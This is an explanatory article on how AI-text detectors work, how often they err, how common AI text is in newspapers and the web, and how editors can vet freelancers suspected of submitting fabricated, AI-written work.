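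## Detecting AI text and measuring how common it is

Editors who suspect that a writer used a chatbot often paste the text into an AI detector. Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press told readers that these tools "aren't very reliable", Tobitt reports. That was a fair description in 2023, but the best current detectors rarely flag text that a person wrote without help. They are much worse at distinguishing a fraud from an honest writer who used a chatbot to tidy a draft.

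### How detectors work

The older method measures how predictable the words are. A language model writes by choosing likely pieces of text, so its writing tends to look unsurprising to another language model. The detector runs the text through a model and notes the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

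A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between five equally likely pieces of text. The detector labels a text as AI-written if the text's perplexity is below a cut-off.

Treating predictable text as AI-written goes wrong in two ways. People also write predictable text, especially in legal notices or in a language they are still learning. And a chatbot can write unpredictable text if someone asks it for something strange, such as a feature about weddings in Minecraft. Binoculars, a free detector from 2024, uses two models to deal with the second problem. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how improbable the second model's predictions for the same passage are under the first. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if a chatbot wrote the text.

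Pangram, the detector that comes up most often in the journalism cases, is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. In a 2024 technical report, the company's Bradley Emi and Max Spero wrote that they collect human texts and have language models write a counterpart to each one, on the same subject and of about the same length. Because the subjects match, the classifier has to learn differences in the writing itself. The company then runs the classifier over a large archive of human writing, finds the texts it wrongly flags as AI, adds them to the training set with new AI counterparts, and trains it again.

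Pangram splits a long text into segments and scores each one before it gives an overall label. It labels the text "mixed" if some segments look human and others look AI-written. Pangram rated Ricardo Hausmann's Financial Times column 79% AI and Stanley Druckenmiller's Wall Street Journal column 100%. These scores describe how much of the text resembles AI writing, not the probability that the columnist did something wrong.

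Which detector works better depends on the text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared Binoculars with a free version of Pangram. Binoculars detected only 15% of the AI text in a test of languages other than English, so they didn't use it on non-English pages. On English pages, Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones.

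An editor can also ask a chatbot who wrote a text. In May 2026, people accused the writer of a story published in Granta of using AI. The magazine asked the chatbot Claude who had written it, and many people mocked Granta for that. The accusation failed, and the story went on to win the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, argue that Granta was only a few months early. They gave 72 language models the same documents and asked who had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was right 94% of the time. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents of average length cost $27 with one of the best models and $376 with Pangram.

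Chatbots give reasons for their verdicts, but the reasons can be poor. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before language models existed as proof that a person wrote the text. When they did this for texts that AI had written from a person's ideas, the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or miss AI writing. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English texts written by people, and it flagged none. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. With a sample of that size, Pangram's actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Pangram also caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI.

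One of that study's authors works for Pangram, so independent tests matter. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the University of Chicago economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found a false-positive rate of 0.08% for Pangram. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 by recent AI models, and both classified all 400 correctly. That result is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would still have a fair chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

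The most relevant check for journalism is to test a detector on articles from before ChatGPT, which almost certainly contain no chatbot prose. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram, ran the company's detector on 5,029 opinion articles that three leading American newspapers published before December 2022. It flagged five, or 0.10%. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.001% for news, a hundred times lower. Even 0.10% is very low, but the difference is a good reason not to rely on a vendor's number.

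Results differ for other kinds of writing. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of medical papers each month before AI writing tools became popular. The rate also depends on which labels count as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when its "mixed" labels counted and the required confidence was lowered.

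Detectors have the most trouble with text that a person wrote and a chatbot then edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but after a language model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. It is debatable whether these are errors, because AI did change the sentences. A newspaper that bans all AI editing may want to know about them, but an editor looking for invented interviews will mostly find people who wanted help with their grammar.

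People who are trying to deceive can evade detection more effectively than these honest writers. The same study found that "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get past detectors, reduced detection to almost nothing. A fake freelancer who sells articles for $500 each has a strong incentive to use one. The 97% detection rate in Desai and colleagues comes from collections in which most of the AI text had not been humanized.

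People writing in a second language used to suffer most from false positives. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays written by Chinese students for a language exam, and on average the detectors classified 61% of them as AI-written. Most of those tools treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and learners tend to choose common words. Desai and colleagues used a newer collection that contains 657 essays by people learning English, and Pangram apparently flagged none of them.

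That bias seems largely gone from the best tools, but it may persist indirectly, because detectors often flag prose that second-language writers asked a chatbot to smooth. In the medical study, papers on global health had the highest flag rate, and the researchers suspected that the people who wrote them more often needed help with English.

### How well people do

Most readers are bad at telling AI text from human writing. In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues showed people stories, news articles and recipes, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early predecessor of ChatGPT. The participants did no better than guessing, and a short training session raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

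*Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes more recent tests on news. One program generates short news items and records the model, style and format used for each. Participants then rate each item on a scale from definitely human to definitely machine-made, and separately rate whether the news seems real. With GPT-4's text, their accuracy was close to chance for some styles of news. More suspicious participants were not more accurate. Participants also got about 10 percentage points worse at recognising fake news as they read more of it, which is discouraging for editors who read many pitches.

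People who often use chatbots for their own writing are far better at detecting AI text. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer hired readers to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were AI-generated and to explain each decision. The frequent chatbot users were very accurate without special training. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article, even though the AI texts included paraphrased and humanised ones. Five people are a tiny sample, and few magazines could have five experts vote on every draft. Still, an editor who uses chatbots every day may be a better judge of AI prose than a colleague who refuses to use them.

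Editors often look for signs of AI writing. Tobitt quotes The Grind's editors on American spelling in Canadian articles, drafts "riddled with em-dashes" and eloquent pitches followed by awkward emails. The Sydney Morning Herald points to groups of three and to short sentences that say what something isn't and then what it is. The mismatch between pitch and emails is a good clue because it suggests that different writers produced them. The other signs are weaker because many people write that way and a cheat can replace every dash in seconds.

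Lou Covey, who edits Cyber Protection Magazine, told Tobitt that AI articles are indistinguishable from mediocre writing and that editors don't need an AI checker to reject them. An editor can turn down a dull pitch without knowing whether AI wrote it, but knowing matters when the article is good or when the editor is about to accuse someone of using AI.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an editor runs 1,000 submissions through a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The table shows the results if 20 of the submissions are AI-written and if 300 are.

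| | 20 AI-written | 300 AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI texts flagged | 18 | 270 |
| AI texts missed | 2 | 30 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | about 20 | 14 |
| Chance that a flagged text is AI-written | 48% | 95% |

Both columns assume the same detector, but a flag is much more likely to be correct in the second. In the first, an editor who accused every flagged writer would be wrong slightly more often than right, because even a 2% error rate among 980 honest writers produces about as many false alarms as there are correct flags among the other 20. The Grind's open call, where the editors suspected seven of about 24 accepted pieces, resembles the second column. A newspaper that checks its regular contributors is probably much closer to the first.

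With a better detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of human texts, the first editor would get about one false alarm, and about 95% of flagged texts would be AI-written. But this assumes that every writer either used AI for everything or didn't use it at all.

Suppose instead that 20 of the 1,000 submissions are entirely AI-written, 100 are by honest people who had a chatbot lightly edit their drafts, and 880 involved no AI. If Pangram flags edited articles as often as it flagged the older edited abstracts, it will flag about 19 of the first group, 64 of the second and one of the third. Fewer than a quarter of the 84 flagged writers would have submitted articles written entirely by AI. The 100 is a guess, and journalism may differ from scientific abstracts, but even reducing the 0.1% figure to zero would not change the result much.

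A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because tools trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram's commercial version out of their main analysis because its errors were too closely correlated with those of the free version to count as independent evidence.

A detector's flag is therefore a good enough reason to question a writer, but not to accuse them publicly of cheating. If an editor declines a pitch because of a false positive, the freelancer loses one sale, which is serious if every editor uses the same detector. A public accusation can damage a writer's reputation for years, and the writer may have no way to disprove it, as Jonathan Alpert found when readers ran his New York Times essay through a detector. Such accusations are also easy to make in bad faith. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, said that members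 of the site already call one another bots just because they disagree.

### A detector can't check an interview

If Wired was right that AI made up Margaux Blanchard's whole article, the two detectors that classified it as probably human were wrong. The detectors may have been weak, somebody may have reworded the text, or an editor at Wired may have changed enough sentences to hide the signs of AI writing.

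Even a perfect detector would not have shown whether the couples and the wedding officiant existed, which is what Wired needed to know. It would only have shown whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Stephen Glass wrote his fabrications for The New Republic himself, so every detector should label them human. An honest reporter who does ten interviews and has a chatbot draft the article from the recordings should get a high AI score.

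A quotation can also be AI-generated without being fabricated. Russell and colleagues describe a story in the Calexico Chronicle, a California newspaper, that Pangram labelled human-written except for a quotation about shade and greenery on school campuses. They think somebody used AI to write the statement and sent it to the reporter. If so, the quotation is genuine in the sense that its source did supply those words.

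An anonymous magazine editor told Tobitt about a freelancer who sent in a finished, well-written 3,000-word article. The editor didn't think ChatGPT or a search for copied text would have exposed it, but happened to be an expert on the subject and immediately saw several things that couldn't be true. After the editor pointed them out, the freelancer sent a second draft within about three hours.

### Press Gazette's list

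The trade title's running list is the most convenient record of AI going wrong in journalism. Tobitt compiles it from other outlets' reports, publishers' own notices and Press Gazette's investigations, and asks readers to email anything she has missed. Her introduction promises some of the main examples, though a heading further down refers to "every confirmed case". By 13 October 2026 it had 33 entries, which fall roughly into these types:

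| What went wrong | Entries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes, invented quotations or copied text from AI tools | 9 | Ars Technica |
| Outside contributors with false identities or invented material | 8 | Margaux Blanchard |
| Writers invented by publishers or their suppliers | 4 | Sports Illustrated |
| Real authors' use of AI in opinion articles | 4 | Financial Times |
| Chatbot replies left in published text | 3 | The Telegraph |
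| Invented or doubtful experts | 2 | "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" |
| Misleading AI images | 2 | Thai police officers |
| A reporter's name on a story she didn't write | 1 | Cleveland.com |

Only about a quarter of the entries involve the kind of deception Goldiee and Blanchard practised. Some of the others are embarrassing rather than dishonest. The Telegraph briefly published a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings in the middle of an article about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Several British newspapers printed an AI-altered picture of Thai policemen in drag from a police station's own Facebook page. Marie Claire Australia left a chatbot's comment on its wording in an article, and the publisher said the reporter had broken no rule.

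A rate calculated from this list would be unreliable because nobody knows how many articles the world's newsrooms published in the same period or how many fakes went unnoticed. The entries also aren't comparable. One covers almost 100 articles by Iranian operators, another covers a single Facebook post, and the Blanchard affair and the resulting purge of essays at Business Insider are listed separately.

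The list has two entries from 2023, none from 2024, ten from 2025 and 21 from 2026. These counts are weak evidence of a trend, because Tobitt probably started the list in spring 2026 and filled in the earlier years afterwards. Her introduction calls the Mississippi Free Press the latest outlet to be caught. The list also omits at least one case from 2024. That August, a reporter at the Cody Enterprise in Wyoming resigned after a journalist from a rival newspaper found that he had published AI-generated quotations. A British trade publication is much more likely to miss a scandal at a small paper than one at The New York Times.

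The list is still good evidence that each kind of failure happens, and it shows how people discovered each one. To measure how common AI text is, researchers have to collect articles whether or not anyone complained about them.

### AI text in newspapers

Russell and colleagues, led from the University of Maryland, measured how common AI text is in American newspapers. From 15 June to 15 September 2025, they checked the news feeds of 1,528 papers about twice a week and downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each. The detector Pangram labelled 9.1% of the 186,507 articles as containing AI text. It classified 5.2% of all the articles as AI-generated and the rest of the 9.1% as mixed.

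The rate of AI text was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It also varied by owner, from under 1% at Hearst's papers to over 15% at two chains of local papers, and was highest for weather reports. This suggests that much of the AI text comes from decisions inside newsrooms. The study doesn't measure how many freelancers are fake, and nobody else seems to have measured it either.

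In the same summer, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Guest authors wrote most of the flagged opinion articles, and regular columnists wrote almost none. The Journal's rate for opinion articles was 5.0%, a year before the dispute over Druckenmiller's column. Most of the flagged articles were mixed, so their authors may have done no more than Hausmann did.

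In a sample of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, only seven disclosed the use of AI. The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and five of those labelled human. Typical errors included fabricated quotations. If the same rates held for the whole collection, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and about 8,500 human ones would contain such a claim. The human total is higher because the collection has far more human articles.

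### How much depends on the detector

False positives can't explain the 9.1%. At its false positive rate on old opinion articles, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 190 of the 186,507 articles, but it flagged 17,059. Those old articles came from three elite newspapers, so Pangram might wrongly flag local journalism more often. But the researchers also followed ten reporters, mostly local ones, whose recent work Pangram had flagged several times. It flagged almost nothing they had published before ChatGPT, 16% of their articles from 2023 and 40% of those from 2025. If these reporters had a style that Pangram mistakes for AI, it would have flagged their older articles as well.

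The researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 it had labelled human. The tools disagreed on only ten of the human articles but on 108 of the AI ones. The researchers attribute this to the tools' different treatment of mixed text, but that is a partial explanation at best, because they had already counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI. GPTZero probably missed AI text in many of the 108. Even if Pangram was wrong about all of them, and equally often in the full collection, the overall figure would fall only from 9.1% to about 8%.

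Missed text could matter more. Researchers can correct a detector's count if they know both of its error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

If Pangram caught 97% of the AI text in newspapers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human articles, the true share would be about 9.3%, almost the same as the raw count. But in the medical study, the detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model. If Pangram caught AI use in newspapers at that rate, the true share would be about 23%. Those authors may have used a model to change only a few sentences, so the two estimates partly measure different things. The lower one is closer to the share of articles with a lot of AI prose, and the higher one is closer to the share written with any help from a chatbot.

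Newer studies of AI use in news differ in their results. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises one that applied several detectors to more than 40,000 articles. That study found a substantial rise in AI use, with local and college outlets adopting it fastest and using it more in introductions than in conclusions. It agrees with the Maryland-led study about local papers, which is useful because a finding supported by several detectors is less likely to come from one tool's quirks.

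*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) found much less AI text in Turkey. The researchers trained their own detector and ran it on randomly chosen articles from three newspapers, one pro-government, one pro-opposition and one in between. On average, it labelled about 2.5% of the articles from 2023 to early 2026 as rewritten by AI, with no clear rise. Turkish newspapers may use AI less, but a detector that wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written articles would produce the same result even if AI had rewritten none of them.

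Two careful estimates of how much of the web is written with AI differ widely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found signs that AI had written or substantially edited one in ten of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at about 24% in August. They corrected for false positives and false negatives, counted AI-edited pages and left out pages with very little text, while Pew reported what one detector flagged. Pew also looked only at English pages, which should have raised its figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. The gap must therefore come from the other differences in method.

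The same problem will affect any attempt to measure whether the 9.1% has grown since 2025. Russell and colleagues have promised to keep adding new articles to a public dashboard. They used version 2 of Pangram for the original count, and the company has since released version 4.1, so a fair comparison would require running the old articles through the new version too.

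## Checks on new freelancers, and what they cost honest ones

An editor can often use a search engine and an email to find out whether a writer exists or has interviewed anyone, which a detector can't establish. The table lists six checks, roughly in order of how much of the editor's time they take.

| Check | What it establishes | Case it would have stopped | How a dishonest writer can get past it |
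| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search the writer's name with each outlet the pitch mentions | Whether the claimed articles exist | Goldiee's pitch to The Local | Steal a real journalist's name, or get false articles published elsewhere first |
| Write to one person the writer claims to have interviewed | Whether that interview took place | Goldiee's pitch to The Local | Name nobody, or only people whom an editor can't trace |
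| Ask for notes, recordings or records | Whether the writer has done any reporting | Blanchard's Gravemont story | Forge them |
| Hold a live video call or meet | Whether the writer is a real person who knows the story | Robson's opinion articles | Turn up well prepared |
| Match the payee to the byline | Whether the name belongs to someone with an account | The Mississippi column | Work for free, or use a real name |
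| Fact-check before publication | Whether the claims and quotations are true | Blanchard's wedding story in Wired | Write a personal essay with no other witnesses |

### How to use them

An editor searching for a freelancer's past articles should look on the publisher's own site. Tobitt quotes a commenter named Mike, who said that Blanchard pitched him and, when he asked for clips, sent two academic papers with her name on the first page. He noticed another surname at the top of the later pages, looked up the titles and found that other people had written both papers. Another writer told a magazine editor about work for The Guardian and The Washington Post, but could link only to Medium, a site where anyone can post.

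Mike added that he might have believed Blanchard if he had seen her articles in well-known publications. A name search works best against a fake writer who hasn't fooled anyone yet. Once the writer has fooled someone, it helps to add words such as "removed" or "editor's note" to the search. Krichel reports that Jimmy Thomson of Canada's National Observer assigned the story about short-term rentals before he discovered that The Washington Post had connected the writer's name to articles that Business Insider and others had retracted.

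An editor who can't find a writer's earlier work online should still ask the writer about it, since some magazines publish only in print and others have closed. An honest writer can usually name an editor who remembers the work.

An editor can test whether any reporting took place by writing to a supposed interviewee at an address found independently of the freelancer. If the pitch lists only people the writer hopes to interview, the editor can at least check that they exist. The anonymous magazine editor who dealt with Blanchard recommended looking up a couple of the proposed sources and dropping the pitch if they don't seem credible.

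Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor at the technology publication Digital Frontier, found with a quick search that companies in some AI-generated pitches did not exist. Stories about ordinary people were much harder to vet, so she began asking writers for identification from their interviewees. The request would put off a lazy cheat, but a determined one could forge a document with an image generator. An honest reporter could also lose an interview with an undocumented worker or a frightened tenant who won't share identification.

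An editor's email to a source can also cause trouble, because the source may have spoken in confidence or may not yet know what the reporter is investigating. The editor should therefore first ask the writer which sources are safe to contact. A writer who says none are safe should be able to offer other evidence.

The Local now gets annotated drafts from all its freelancers, Hune-Brown told Krichel. The writer marks the source of each fact and quotation, such as a recording, a document or a phone interview. Each annotation gives the editor something specific to check, although a chatbot can invent annotations, and Stephen Glass forged his notes long before chatbots. Honest writers also have to go back to their sources to annotate a draft. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica would probably have noticed that his quotations weren't in Scott Shambaugh's blog post if he had needed to mark where he found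 them.

A video call is most useful if the editor asks how the writer will report the story. Krichel's first call with the man behind one of the near-identical pitches to The Tyee lasted a minute and a half before the sound failed and he hung up. On a second call, he would have satisfied an editor who only wanted to see a face, but he said that he had no plans to interview anyone.

Video calls are also becoming easier to fake. In 2024, criminals used faked video of colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. Few people would go to that much trouble for a £1,000 article, but the software keeps getting cheaper. Editors can avoid the problem by meeting a writer in person, if the writer lives nearby.

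Checking that the payee's name matches the byline takes only a minute or two, but publications usually do it last. If Wired and the Mississippi Free Press had asked for bank details with the contract, both would have had reason to be suspicious before publication.

A full fact-check takes hours, but a partial one can expose a writer who invents freely. If an article has ten quotations and the writer made up all of them, checking any one is enough. If five are false, an editor who checks three at random has only a 1 in 12 chance of missing all the false ones. A partial check works much less well when only one of the ten is invented, which is the kind of mistake an honest writer with an AI tool is more likely to make.

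### Goldiee's pitch

The Local could check much of Goldiee's pitch. A search for her name with the Canadian publications she listed found nothing, and an email to Danielle Martin, the doctor she had quoted, brought a denial. These two checks were enough to reject the pitch, and might take an editor 15 minutes, plus the wait for Martin's reply. If The Local had made them before its story meeting, it would not have agreed to assign the story.

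The slower checks would have been less decisive. Goldiee insisted by email that she had done the interviews herself, and on the phone she answered every question for about five minutes. An editor who hadn't already heard from Martin might have decided that she was nervous or new to Toronto. The quicker checks gave Hune-Brown something specific to ask about.

Goldiee also made the checks easy by telling unnecessary lies. Hune-Brown told Krichel that Goldiee's pitch stood out because it was "so full of lies", which made it a little more convincing. If she had mentioned only The Guardian and Dwell, which really had published her, and said she hoped to interview Martin, she would have passed both checks.

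An editor could still have caught that more careful version by writing to someone quoted in one of her clips. The designer Young Huh could have told any editor who asked that she had never spoken to Goldiee. Checking a clip this way takes no longer than writing to a source in the pitch, and it also works if the writer has not started reporting the new story.

### What newsrooms changed

The Ottawa Citizen adopted the strictest rules after it found out about Daniel Robson, who had avoided every request to meet. Tobitt reports that people who pitch opinion articles to the paper must now live in Ottawa or spend time there often. They must also agree to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photograph. These rules would almost certainly have stopped Robson. They suit a local opinion page, where readers expect the writers to know the city, but a magazine with contributors on five continents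 couldn't copy them.

John Travis of Science said that editors will need to speak to writers by phone and Zoom, but called this "probably not a perfect system either". A phone call alone would not have exposed the person posing as Caroline Williams unless the editor knew Williams's voice. On Zoom, an editor could have compared the caller with photographs on the real Williams's website.

Wired's management said stories by first-time contributors should generally get a fact-check and a final edit by a senior editor. The wedding story got neither, so the magazine needed to make sure its editors couldn't skip these steps when they were busy. It has said only that it acted to prevent a repeat. Business Insider has been similarly vague, telling staff it had "bolstered" its verification protocols.

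Policy Options promised to take extra steps to establish contributors' identity and expertise, and said it would not publish articles by writers who had failed to disclose their use of AI. The Mississippi Free Press is writing a public AI policy and organising training for its staff. *Columbia Journalism Review* interviewed several people about newsroom AI policies in July 2026, and all of them said a policy is not enough without training and some form of oversight.

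The Grind said it would vet writers, check facts early and use AI detection software. Early fact-checking has the best evidence of the three, because it caught the seven suspect articles before the food issue went to print. But this happened once, at a small magazine whose editors already knew something was wrong.

The Local announced an AI policy a week after its article about Goldiee, promising that real people write and edit its stories, take its photographs and create its illustrations. The policy allows AI for routine tasks such as transcription and data analysis, with human verification at every step, and commits the magazine to fact-checking all its stories to guard against AI use. Readers can hold the magazine to these promises, but a dishonest freelancer can ignore them, so the annotated drafts and fact-checking probably protect The Local much more than the policy itself does.

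Another Canadian outlet's experience suggests the same. In December 2025 The Tyee (2025) published a policy written by a committee of reporters, editors, and audience and business staff. It says people write the site's articles and gather and verify the news behind them. The three near-identical pitches arrived less than seven weeks later. Whoever sent them either hadn't read the policy or didn't care about it.

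No newsroom seems to have published figures showing whether its new rules work. A fall in known fakes would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that there were fewer fakes or that more went unnoticed. It would be more useful to know how many new writers an outlet checked, how many it turned away, and how many of the rejected writers later proved to be genuine.

### Advice from regulators and unions

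IPSO, which regulates most British newspapers and magazines, held a webinar on AI and disinformation. Michael McManus, a think-tank researcher, proposed "verify, then trust" as the new standard for journalists, according to *How Reach and Immediate are rising to the AI disinformation challenge*. An AI assistant drafted that article and a person edited it, so its longer quotations may be less reliable than its account of the advice.

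Dominic Ponsford, the editor-in-chief of Press Gazette, told the webinar that journalists should assume an unsolicited email is AI-generated until they have evidence that it isn't. He recommended calling sources directly or checking their LinkedIn profiles, which he considers harder to forge. He also warned against trusting an expert just because other publications have quoted them, since Press Gazette had found invented people who appeared in perhaps 50 places.

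Gary Rogers described a tool that the newspaper group Reach is giving all its journalists. It flags suspicious emails, checks whether the sender seems legitimate, and looks for evidence of the person online beyond pages that only refer to one another. If it works, it could help editors avoid relying on one another's mistakes, as they did with Robson. But a 22-year-old who has never published anything may also have little such evidence online. The tool's warnings are only advisory, so the journalist still has to decide what they mean.

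The webinar's advice was not binding. The Editors' Code, which IPSO enforces, already requires publications to take care not to publish inaccurate information, and it makes editors responsible for outside contributors as well as staff. IPSO often becomes involved only after a reader complains. The Media Leader's *This article was written by a human* describes a Hull Daily Mail article about property laws that readers might be unknowingly breaking. One of the laws did not exist. After a complaint to IPSO, the newspaper admitted that it had taken the information from the internet without checking it properly, but nobody established whether AI had invented the law.

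In the same column, Raymond Snoddy suggests a modest code of practice on AI for freelancers, who might have to sign a statement of what they may use AI for. He compares this to Financial Times journalists declaring the shares they own. A signed statement would help honest writers who don't know the rules and strengthen a publisher's case against someone who broke them, but it wouldn't stop somebody using a false name, who would sign it anyway.

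Journalists' unions have focused more on protecting their members from publishers' use of AI than on how editors should vet strangers. The two issues are connected because vetting usually takes freelancers' time as well as editors', and nobody pays the freelancers for it.

### The cost to editors and writers

The Grind accepted 24 pitches for its food issue, including seven suspected fakes. If its editors had spent ten minutes on each pitch, searching for the writer's name and emailing a source, the checks would have taken four hours. Suppose every writer who passed then got a half-hour call and a two-hour fact-check. If the quick checks had caught all seven fakes, the editors would have avoided 17.5 hours of further work, but checking the other 17 writers would still have taken 42.5 hours.

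Some of The Grind's volunteer editors answer emails late at night after paid work. Fernando Arce told J-Source that there is no budget for the kind of fact-checking that magazines need. The Grind also pointed out that interns and junior reporters traditionally did this work, and that their jobs were among the first to go when publishers cut costs.

Live calls may be worth the time because they would reduce a fake freelancer's earnings more than an honest one's. In the earlier comparison of fees, an honest freelancer sent ten pitches for each $300 article sold, and a fake one sent 100. If every editor asked for a half-hour call before considering a pitch, the honest freelancer would spend five more hours per sale, and earnings would fall from about $5.50 to $5 an hour. The fake freelancer would spend 50 more hours per sale and earn less than $5 an hour, down from about $26.

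Hanna Raskin's decision to take pitches by phone makes sense even if she never catches anyone lying, because the calls would restore some of the effort that a pitch used to require. But her form brings in only three to five pitches a week. At half an hour per call, an editor with 50 pitches would need 25 hours, and would probably speak only to the writers whose pitches seemed promising.

Many editors take the easier option of working with people they already know, which Snoddy calls the safest route. When Krichel spoke to Thomson and Hune-Brown in May 2026, neither had put out a call for pitches since their own encounters with false writers. Thomson said it was sad that he had become far more sceptical of writers who were new to him or lacked a recommendation from a colleague he knew.

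Beginners lose the most. Hune-Brown had always tried to answer every thoughtful pitch. When he returned to his inbox after weeks of investigating Goldiee, he assumed that some of the other pitches came from promising young writers, but The Local reports that he couldn't bear to look for them and closed his laptop. Those writers may have concluded that their ideas were bad.

Hune-Brown wants to give about two of every seven stories to new and emerging writers, and developing such writers is part of The Local's mandate. He told Krichel that people who hadn't attended a prestigious journalism school used to be able to reach editors they didn't know with a strong pitch. If editors rely on recommendations instead, people who attended those schools will have another advantage.

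Writers abroad also face more suspicion. Hune-Brown considers it a red flag if a writer lives in a different country from the story. That is sensible for a feature about restaurants in suburban Toronto, but living abroad would be a poor reason to reject a reporter in Lagos who wants to write about Lagos. Several fake writers apparently worked from Nigeria, and editors may now be warier of honest Nigerian journalists as a result. Editors can reduce this unfairness by asking where the reporting will happen rather than where the writer lives.

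The checks are most dangerous for people who use a pseudonym for safety, such as a journalist writing about a government that imprisons its critics. They may have good reasons to stay off camera and have payment sent to somebody else, both of which would count against an ordinary freelancer. One editor can usually verify the writer's identity privately, perhaps through a press-freedom organisation that knows them, and the publication can tell readers that the name is a pseudonym. A photograph in the newspaper's files would still be a risk if somebody stole or leaked it.

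There is little systematic evidence of how the checks have affected freelancers. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute put out an open call about generative AI and received 45 responses from freelancers and commissioning editors. Krichel reports that some blamed AI for a decline in work, some were getting more work and some saw no change. Many more freelancers than Adami expected said AI had made them more organised and efficient, according to the extract published by Giving Compass.

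Those 45 people chose to respond, and freelancers who had given up journalism were probably less likely to see the call. Their responses therefore can't show how many beginners have lost commissions because editors no longer trust strangers. Adami warned that editors' growing scepticism could create obstacles for young journalists, as editors look beyond the pitch to earlier articles and contacts.

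### Reporting or an established voice

Hune-Brown and Carmine Starnino of The Walrus disagree about what an editor should now look for. In the conversation that The Local reprinted, Starnino said he used to ask whether a pitch was interesting enough to report. He now asks more often whether there is "a mind at work here" that readers would want to spend time with. He is therefore moving towards experienced writers who have built careers around a distinctive voice. He thinks chatbots can copy the surface of their sentences but not the substance.

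Hune-Brown said he had probably thought the same a year earlier, but he no longer believes he can recognise a person behind a piece of writing. He now most values reporting by someone who has sat through events and phoned people, sometimes people nobody else has spoken to.

Hune-Brown's approach is better for catching fake writers, because reporting leaves evidence outside the article. An editor can call the person quoted or look up the hearing the writer attended. Voice exists only on the page, where a language model can imitate it, and an impostor can claim an established writer's whole career, as the false Williams did. Starnino's approach takes much less work, though. If he has known an essayist for ten years, he can call them on a number he already has.

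The choice also affects who gets published. A student can't have an established voice, but can attend six eviction hearings and send an editor the notes. But few students can afford to spend days on this before anyone has agreed to pay them. An editor could offer a small fee for the first day of reporting and decide on the full commission after seeing the notes. Starnino suggested combining the two, so that writers with their own voice also do original reporting. Hune-Brown agreed that a body of work is the easiest way to tell that someone is legitimate, but called this "kind of tragic".

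He has since tried to get to know young writers before they pitch, and told Krichel that he now meets more of them for coffee. He also advises freelancers to introduce themselves to editors without proposing a story. An introduction by email doesn't prove much, since Goldiee had sent him one months before her first pitch. Meeting in person is much better evidence, but it favours writers who live in Toronto and are free during the day.

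### Verifying a writer once

Thomson would like a portal, perhaps run by the Canadian Association of Journalists, where journalists could verify their identity once and then pitch many editors. Freelancers would not have to repeat the same video call for every magazine, and a small publication such as The Grind could rely on identity checks it couldn't afford to run itself. No such portal seems to exist yet.

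Press cards are a partial model. In Britain, the National Union of Journalists and other organisations issue the UK Press Card to people who gather news professionally, and a central scheme can confirm that a card is genuine. An editor would still have to check that the card belonged to the person quoting its number. Beginners, who most need an editor's trust, may not qualify for a card until they have sold some work.

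If a portal approved a fake writer, every editor who used it could make the same mistake, much as Canadian editors did when they relied on one another's judgement of Robson. The portal's operators could reduce that risk by stating exactly what they had checked and by warning all its editors if they withdrew an approval. Editors would still have to contact sources, because a portal would not stop a real person from inventing interviews.

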